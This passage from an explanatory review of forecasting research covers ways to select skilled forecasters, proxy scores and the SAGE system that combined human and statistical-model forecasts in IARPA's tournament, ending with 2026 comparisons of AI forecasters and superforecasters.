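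In the second season, Himmelstein and colleagues tested whether the results held for paid workers. They cut the tests from 106 items to 36, and the tests and demographics still explained 11% of the variance. The number-series test was the best predictor of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.30. Education no longer helped predict accuracy, perhaps because only 11% of the workers had a bachelor's degree.

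Two of the shortened tests were very unreliable. People's answers to different items on the political quiz were essentially uncorrelated, and answers on the open-mindedness questionnaire were only slightly more consistent. Questionnaire scores also barely correlated with accuracy, so it is hard to believe the dominance analysis's estimate that thinking style accounts for 27% of the explained variance.

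Activity was less informative in this season because the paid workers all did similar amounts of work. Past accuracy was the best performance measure from the first check, after 20 questions had resolved, when the average worker had made only nine forecasts on them. Skill estimates were also more stable between the two halves of the season, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66. But the model with IRT explained only 35% of the variance after 80 questions and needed 200 to reach 53%. With so many questions open, each received fewer forecasts.

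### What better selection did for the crowd

Himmelstein and colleagues also used their predictions to weight forecasters by rank and scored the weighted crowds on the final questions of each season. These are the crowds' average daily Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Basis for the weights | Season one (64 questions) | Season two (98 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted mean) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
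| Traits only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Past performance, simple average | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Past performance, time-adjusted | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Past performance, IRT | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Traits and simple average | 0.242 | 0.325 |
| Traits and time-adjusted average | 0.242 | 0.325 |
| Traits and IRT | 0.236 | 0.325 |

All the weighted crowds beat the plain average, by up to 13% in the first season and 5% in the second. The choice of skill measure mattered much less. IRT had a small advantage over the simple average in the first season and none in the second. The researchers treated each day's score as a separate observation in their significance tests, which makes small differences look more certain than they are with only 64 or 98 questions.

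Traits alone produced about nine tenths of the best improvement in the first season and half of it in the second, so a short numerical test looks worthwhile for a new tournament. But Himmelstein and colleagues used resolved questions to set the weight of each trait. A team with no resolved questions would have to take those weights from an earlier tournament, and the change in education's value between the two seasons suggests that they might not transfer well.

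The study also doesn't compare these weights with the contribution-weighted model, so it can't show whether measuring skill works better than measuring what a person adds to the crowd.

### Using the crowd in place of the outcome

Another way to avoid the cold-start problem is to score people against the crowd's forecast before the outcome is known. If the crowd is usually more accurate than its members, people who agree with it should usually be more accurate too. This idea builds on earlier work by Witkowski, Atanasov and others, and Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) tested it in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*.

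Slides on the experiment, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, define two such proxy scores. The distance score is the sum of squared differences between a person's probabilities and the crowd's. The expected Brier score is the score the person would get on average if the crowd's probabilities were correct. For probabilities f and crowd probabilities c, a little algebra shows that

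expected Brier score = Σ(f − c)² + Σc(1 − c).

The first sum is the distance score and the second is the same for everyone, so the two scores rank people identically on any one question at any one time.

For example, suppose the crowd gives an event an 80% chance, Ann says 75% and Ben says 40%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.325 and 0.64, so Ann ranks well above Ben. If the event doesn't happen, however, Ann's actual Brier score is 1.125 and Ben's is 0.32, so the proxy has ranked Ben lower for disagreeing with a crowd that was wrong.

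In the experiment, paid online participants forecast the same events in five rounds, three weeks apart, before the US election of November 2020. The questions covered the election, the economy and COVID-19. Of 406 participants, 175 completed every round. Because they all answered the same questions at the same times, the researchers didn't have to adjust for choice of question or timing.

Across the whole study, people's expected Brier scores correlated at 0.66 with their actual ones. The researchers then divided the 11 questions they analyzed into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group correlated at 0.43, on average, with actual scores on the other, almost as well as actual scores on the first group did. But the analysis covered only 11 questions from a single autumn, and their outcomes weren't independent, since the pandemic also affected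 the economy and the election.

The person with the best proxy score in the earlier rounds was about as accurate in later ones as the average of a much larger random group. The same person came first every time, which could have been luck, so the researchers also drew people at random from the 50 with the best proxy scores. These people still did better than people drawn from the whole sample, and the gain was largest for very small groups. A few people chosen by proxy score were nearly as accurate as the whole crowd, though using the scores didn't make the whole crowd more accurate.

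Proxy scores worked mainly by screening out people who made large errors, but they were less useful for telling good forecasters from excellent ones. One would expect this, because someone who copies the crowd exactly gets the best proxy score, despite having a contribution score of zero. It would make sense to use proxy scores to remove weak forecasters early and contribution scores to find people with something to add once questions resolve.

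Forecasters may also copy others if they know how the organizers will score them. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho suggest asking forecasters separately what they expect others to believe. Rewarding accurate answers to that question gives people no reason to misreport their own forecasts.

In the larger GJP data set, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that proxy scores on one half of a person's questions correlated at 0.60 with standardized Brier scores on the other half, not far below the 0.74 for past accuracy. People's first forecasts on each question alone gave a correlation of 0.52. The most accurate forecasters tended to start with probabilities close to the crowd's but more extreme, and then to update often in small steps. People's ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with accuracy.

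IRT did surprisingly badly in the same data. Its skill estimates correlated at only 0.22 with accuracy on the other half of the questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that IRT works best when most people answer most questions, which rarely happens in an open tournament. The comparison also favors standardized Brier scores, because they were the measure of accuracy.

### Explanations and short tests

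Forecasters often explain their reasoning, so organizers can also judge these explanations before a question resolves. Karvetski and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o score 55,463 written explanations from the GJP for 60 patterns, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. They thank Budescu for discussions, but he is not a coauthor.

A composite of these scores correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and at 0.51 with people's accuracy over a season. The second figure covers people who wrote at least ten explanations, so it doesn't show how well a single explanation predicts someone's accuracy. When the researchers trained the composite on one season and applied it to the next, it predicted people's accuracy with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.70 for their accuracy in the previous season. Like proxy scores, the composite was better at identifying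 weak forecasters than the best ones.

GJP forecasters had also rated some of the explanations for usefulness. Among people with rated explanations, the correlation with accuracy was 0.40 for the ratings and 0.50 for the composite. The raters strongly favored longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

Himmelstein has also continued the work on testing with Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute. Their *Forecasting Proficiency Test* aims to measure forecasting ability in an hour. Budescu isn't an author of the 2024 version, but he, Ho and Himmelstein wrote the reference paper for one of the tests the project tried, a measure of whether people's probabilities are consistent with one another. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the same project, uses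 IRT to choose each person's next test based on their earlier scores, so that nobody has to take them all.

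## Combining human and machine forecasts in the SAGE system

In HFC's second season, some questions received only a handful of human forecasts on a given day, too few for better weighting to help. Statistical models can forecast any number of questions, but they need historical data and do badly when circumstances change. SAGE showed some forecasters a model's prediction before they gave their own, and it included the models' forecasts along with people's when it calculated the crowd's answer.

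### The models

Morstatter and colleagues give the example of a question about where Japan's Nikkei 225 share index would close on 11 January 2019. The possible answers were below 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, and above 21,750. For a question like this, SAGE charted the index's past values and projected them forward with a time-series model. Its main model was ARIMA, which predicts a series from its recent values and the model's recent errors. For example, if the model predicts 21,150 and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 600, the three answers get probabilities of 16%, 68% and 16%.

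Some questions, such as whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged military attack before February 2019, had no time series to forecast from. For these, SAGE looked up similar events in a database and showed forecasters a heatmap of how often they had happened. It also had special models for elections and for leaders leaving office. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the models for questions without time series either covered very few of them or weren't accurate. Only about 45% of the second season's questions clearly suited time-series models.

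HFC's rules required the models to run automatically. The team could fix bugs but couldn't choose a model or data source by hand for a particular question, and it sometimes learned of new data only a couple of hours before a question opened. Simple models did best under these conditions. The most accurate of 28 candidates averaged the forecasts from ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones. It clearly beat a recurrent neural network. Most of the poor forecasts came from bad data. The OECD, for example, revises its historical figures when it updates a series.

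On 153 questions, this best model was more accurate than the plain average of people's forecasts and slightly less accurate than the best weighted combination of them. The scores of the model and the weighted crowd had a correlation of only 0.3, as they did well on different questions, so combining them could improve accuracy. Choosing between them case by case would have been harder. Late in the season, the team trained a classifier to predict which model forecasts would beat the crowd, but its AUC was only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

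### The aggregation rule

SAGE's most accurate entry calculated its forecasts in five steps:

1. Keep the newest 40% of the human forecasts on a question.
2. Discount the older forecasts among these exponentially.
3. Give more weight to people with accurate records, people who update often in small steps, and people who write longer explanations with more sources and numbers.
4. Recalibrate twice. Make each person's forecast less extreme, because individuals tend to be overconfident, and then make the average more extreme, because averages tend to be too cautious.
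5. Add the model's forecast, counting it as eight average forecasters on time-series questions and as four on others.

The entry also weighted people more unequally as their records grew, and its combined forecasts went from slightly moderated at the start of the season to slightly extremized at the end. This is a sensible response to the cold-start problem, since early differences between people's records are mostly luck.

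The last step gives the model more influence when the crowd is small. Suppose the crowd's forecast on a time-series question is 60% and the model's is 80%. With 20 average forecasters, the combined forecast is (20 × 60 + 8 × 80)/28, or about 66%. With only two, it is 76%. The model also gains influence when the human forecasts are old or come from people with poor records. SAGE's original rule instead gave the model a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight. If that fraction were a quarter, the combined forecast would be 64% regardless of the crowd's size.

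### Why recent forecasts count more

Forecasting gets easier as a deadline approaches, so an average that weights all forecasts equally mixes well-informed ones with outdated ones. But keeping only the latest forecasts leaves a smaller crowd, whose errors cancel less well. In *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) study this trade-off with HFC data and the European Central Bank's survey of economists.

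The best age cutoff for forecasts depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose each forecast has its own independent error with a variance of 1, and the older forecasts also share an error with a variance of 0.3 because they were all made before the same recent news. Dropping the old forecasts then raises the error variance of the average from 0.21 to 0.25 if four of ten forecasts are new, but lowers it from 0.12 to 0.03 if 40 of 100 are new.

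SAGE's fixed share of 40% therefore suits questions with many forecasts better than those with few. It also depends on people returning to questions they have already answered. Nine in ten ACES volunteers never did, but SAGE required its paid workers to use three of their five weekly forecasts to update earlier ones where possible.

### The 2019 trial

In HFC's second season, SAGE randomly assigned its forecasters to three conditions. One group saw news articles and, where available, charts of past data. Another also saw forecasts from an ARIMA model on the charts. A third could choose among models, change the period of data the models used and adjust the resulting forecasts. A separate control group had neither charts nor model forecasts, which were available for 177 of the 398 questions.

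SAGE's best official entry had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the best control entry's 0.3398. This matches IARPA's own figure for the program. Each side could submit dozens of entries, so both scores are the best of many. Among the experimental entries, SAGE's best score was 0.3052 and the control's was 0.3325, an improvement of 8%. Either way, the lead was small relative to the variation between questions. Benjamin and colleagues put it at about an eighth of a standard deviation.

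Mesch (2020), in *It’s Not Magic, It’s Science*, an article from the University of Southern California, quotes Morstatter as saying that SAGE's forecasters were beating the control system thanks to the machine models. The team's later analysis doesn't support this well. Benjamin and colleagues reran the season to see how SAGE's lead grew as they added each part of the winning entry:

| Forecasts combined by SAGE's algorithm | Lead over the best control entry | Share of the full lead |
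|---|---|---|
| Control group's people | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control group's and SAGE's people | 0.032 | 97% |
| Both groups' people and the models | 0.033 | 100% |

The better result in the first row comes from combining the control group's own forecasts differently, without any machine forecasts. The main change was to extremize less, especially early in the season. The GJP had gained a lot from extremizing, so the right amount evidently depends on the crowd and the questions.

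The largest increase came from adding SAGE's people. The winning entry drew on 1,085 forecasters and the control entry on 538, so the two differed in crowd size as well as in the use of machines. The larger crowd alone probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The control group had made about 200 forecasts per question, counting updates, and averaging 400 instead of 200 barely helps when errors are correlated. More people would help most in a question's first days, or if the two groups tended to make different mistakes. A fair test would add a second crowd of the same size without charts or models, but Benjamin and colleagues don't report one.

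Adding the models at the end accounted for only 3% of the lead. This figure may understate their influence, because 357 of SAGE's participants could see machine forecasts, and the breakdown counts anything they learned from them as human input.

A separate analysis, limited to questions for which SAGE's strongest model was available, gives a better idea of how much the models helped. The combined forecasts of people who could see model forecasts were 6% more accurate than those of people who couldn't, and adding the model during aggregation improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

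Fewer than half of the season's questions had good time-series models. If those questions were about as hard as the others, the two gains together come to about 4% over the whole season, less than half of SAGE's lead. The models probably accounted for even less of the lead than that, because two thirds of the people in the winning entry never saw a model forecast.

### Did seeing a model make people more accurate?

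To compare individuals, Benjamin and colleagues standardized the Brier scores within each question, so that zero is average and lower is better.

| Condition | People | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Data charts | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecasts | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable models | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

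The control group had the best mean and median scores, so the typical SAGE forecaster was, if anything, slightly less accurate than someone without charts or models. The two groups with models beat the control group only at the 25th percentile, the cutoff for the best quarter of scores. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw model predictions averaged −0.618, against −0.545 in the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled people but not average ones, presumably because it takes skill to know when a model is wrong.

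That conclusion needs some caution because scores in the group with charts and model forecasts also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 1.14 compared with 0.96 in the control group. A wider spread produces better scores at the top and worse ones at the bottom, even if nobody has become better at using the information.

The control group also used a different website, so comparing it with the SAGE groups mixes the effect of the website with that of the models. Comparing the two SAGE groups with charts avoids this problem, and the group that saw model forecasts did better on all three measures. The difference in means was only 0.012, but more than half of the questions had no model forecast to show, which would make any real effect look smaller.

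The adjustable models were meant to overcome "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to prefer human advice and to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. Earlier experiments had found that people accept an algorithm more easily if they can adjust it, but SAGE's forecasters rarely used the controls. The group that had the controls had the best mean of the three SAGE conditions, but it did not do well on the questions with charts, so the adjustable models probably don't explain its result.

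### Covering more questions with the same people

The models may be more useful when there are too many questions for the crowd. Benjamin and colleagues simulated this situation by deleting random groups of forecasters and recalculating the combined forecasts. As the crowd shrank, accuracy fell less when the combination included a model. The aggregation rule makes this likely, since a model that counts as eight people has much more influence in a crowd of five than in a crowd of 100.

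This result supports IARPA's original plan to leave routine questions to models. But the simulation covered only questions for which the strongest model was available, so it can't show that models would make up for missing human forecasters on questions about coups or military attacks, where SAGE's models were weak.

SAGE also improved its forecasters' accuracy by ranking the open questions for each person, based on the questions they had chosen and done well on before. It used an early language model to judge which questions were similar. After two months, people with personal rankings began to do consistently better than people who saw a standard list, and their Brier scores ended up about 7% lower.

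In a simulation with plain averages, the team dropped the worst performers each time a batch of questions resolved. This improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.376 while using only 61% of the forecasts. When the team also limited the number of forecasts on popular questions, it used only 38% of the forecasts and the score was 0.375. Discarding forecasts at random slightly worsened the score to 0.402. These reductions didn't require time-series models, so they would also have been possible in a purely human tournament.

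SAGE researchers also tested training by randomly assigning some people to a half-hour cartoon lesson on probability and on how far to trust a model, while others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained group became more accurate by about half a standard deviation. Because the lesson covered both subjects, this result can't show whether people had learned to use the models better or become better forecasters in general.

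### Preferring advice and using it

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) studied people's reactions to machine advice more directly, with money from the same IARPA grant as SAGE. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* reports two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events and could revise their forecasts after receiving advice. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred advice that combined the two, whatever the subject.

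These preferences did not affect how persuasive the advice was. Its persuasiveness depended mainly on how far it was from a person's own forecast and how confident the advisor was relative to that person. If forecasters on a platform like SAGE behave the same way, asking them whether they trust algorithms will reveal little about whether they will use one.

People in those studies received advice without asking for it. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants first had to choose an advisor. They tended to choose a hybrid advisor when one was available, but they revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever advisor they chose, and having the hybrid option didn't make them more accurate. When advice cost something, participants asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy from it.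 They may have bought it mainly when they needed it most, so the larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that paying made them use advice better.

### Language models as forecasters

SAGE's time-series models couldn't interpret a news report, but current AI systems built on language models can, and they now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI agents in five of the top ten places in a summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.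 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so choosing the right forecasters matters for machines too.
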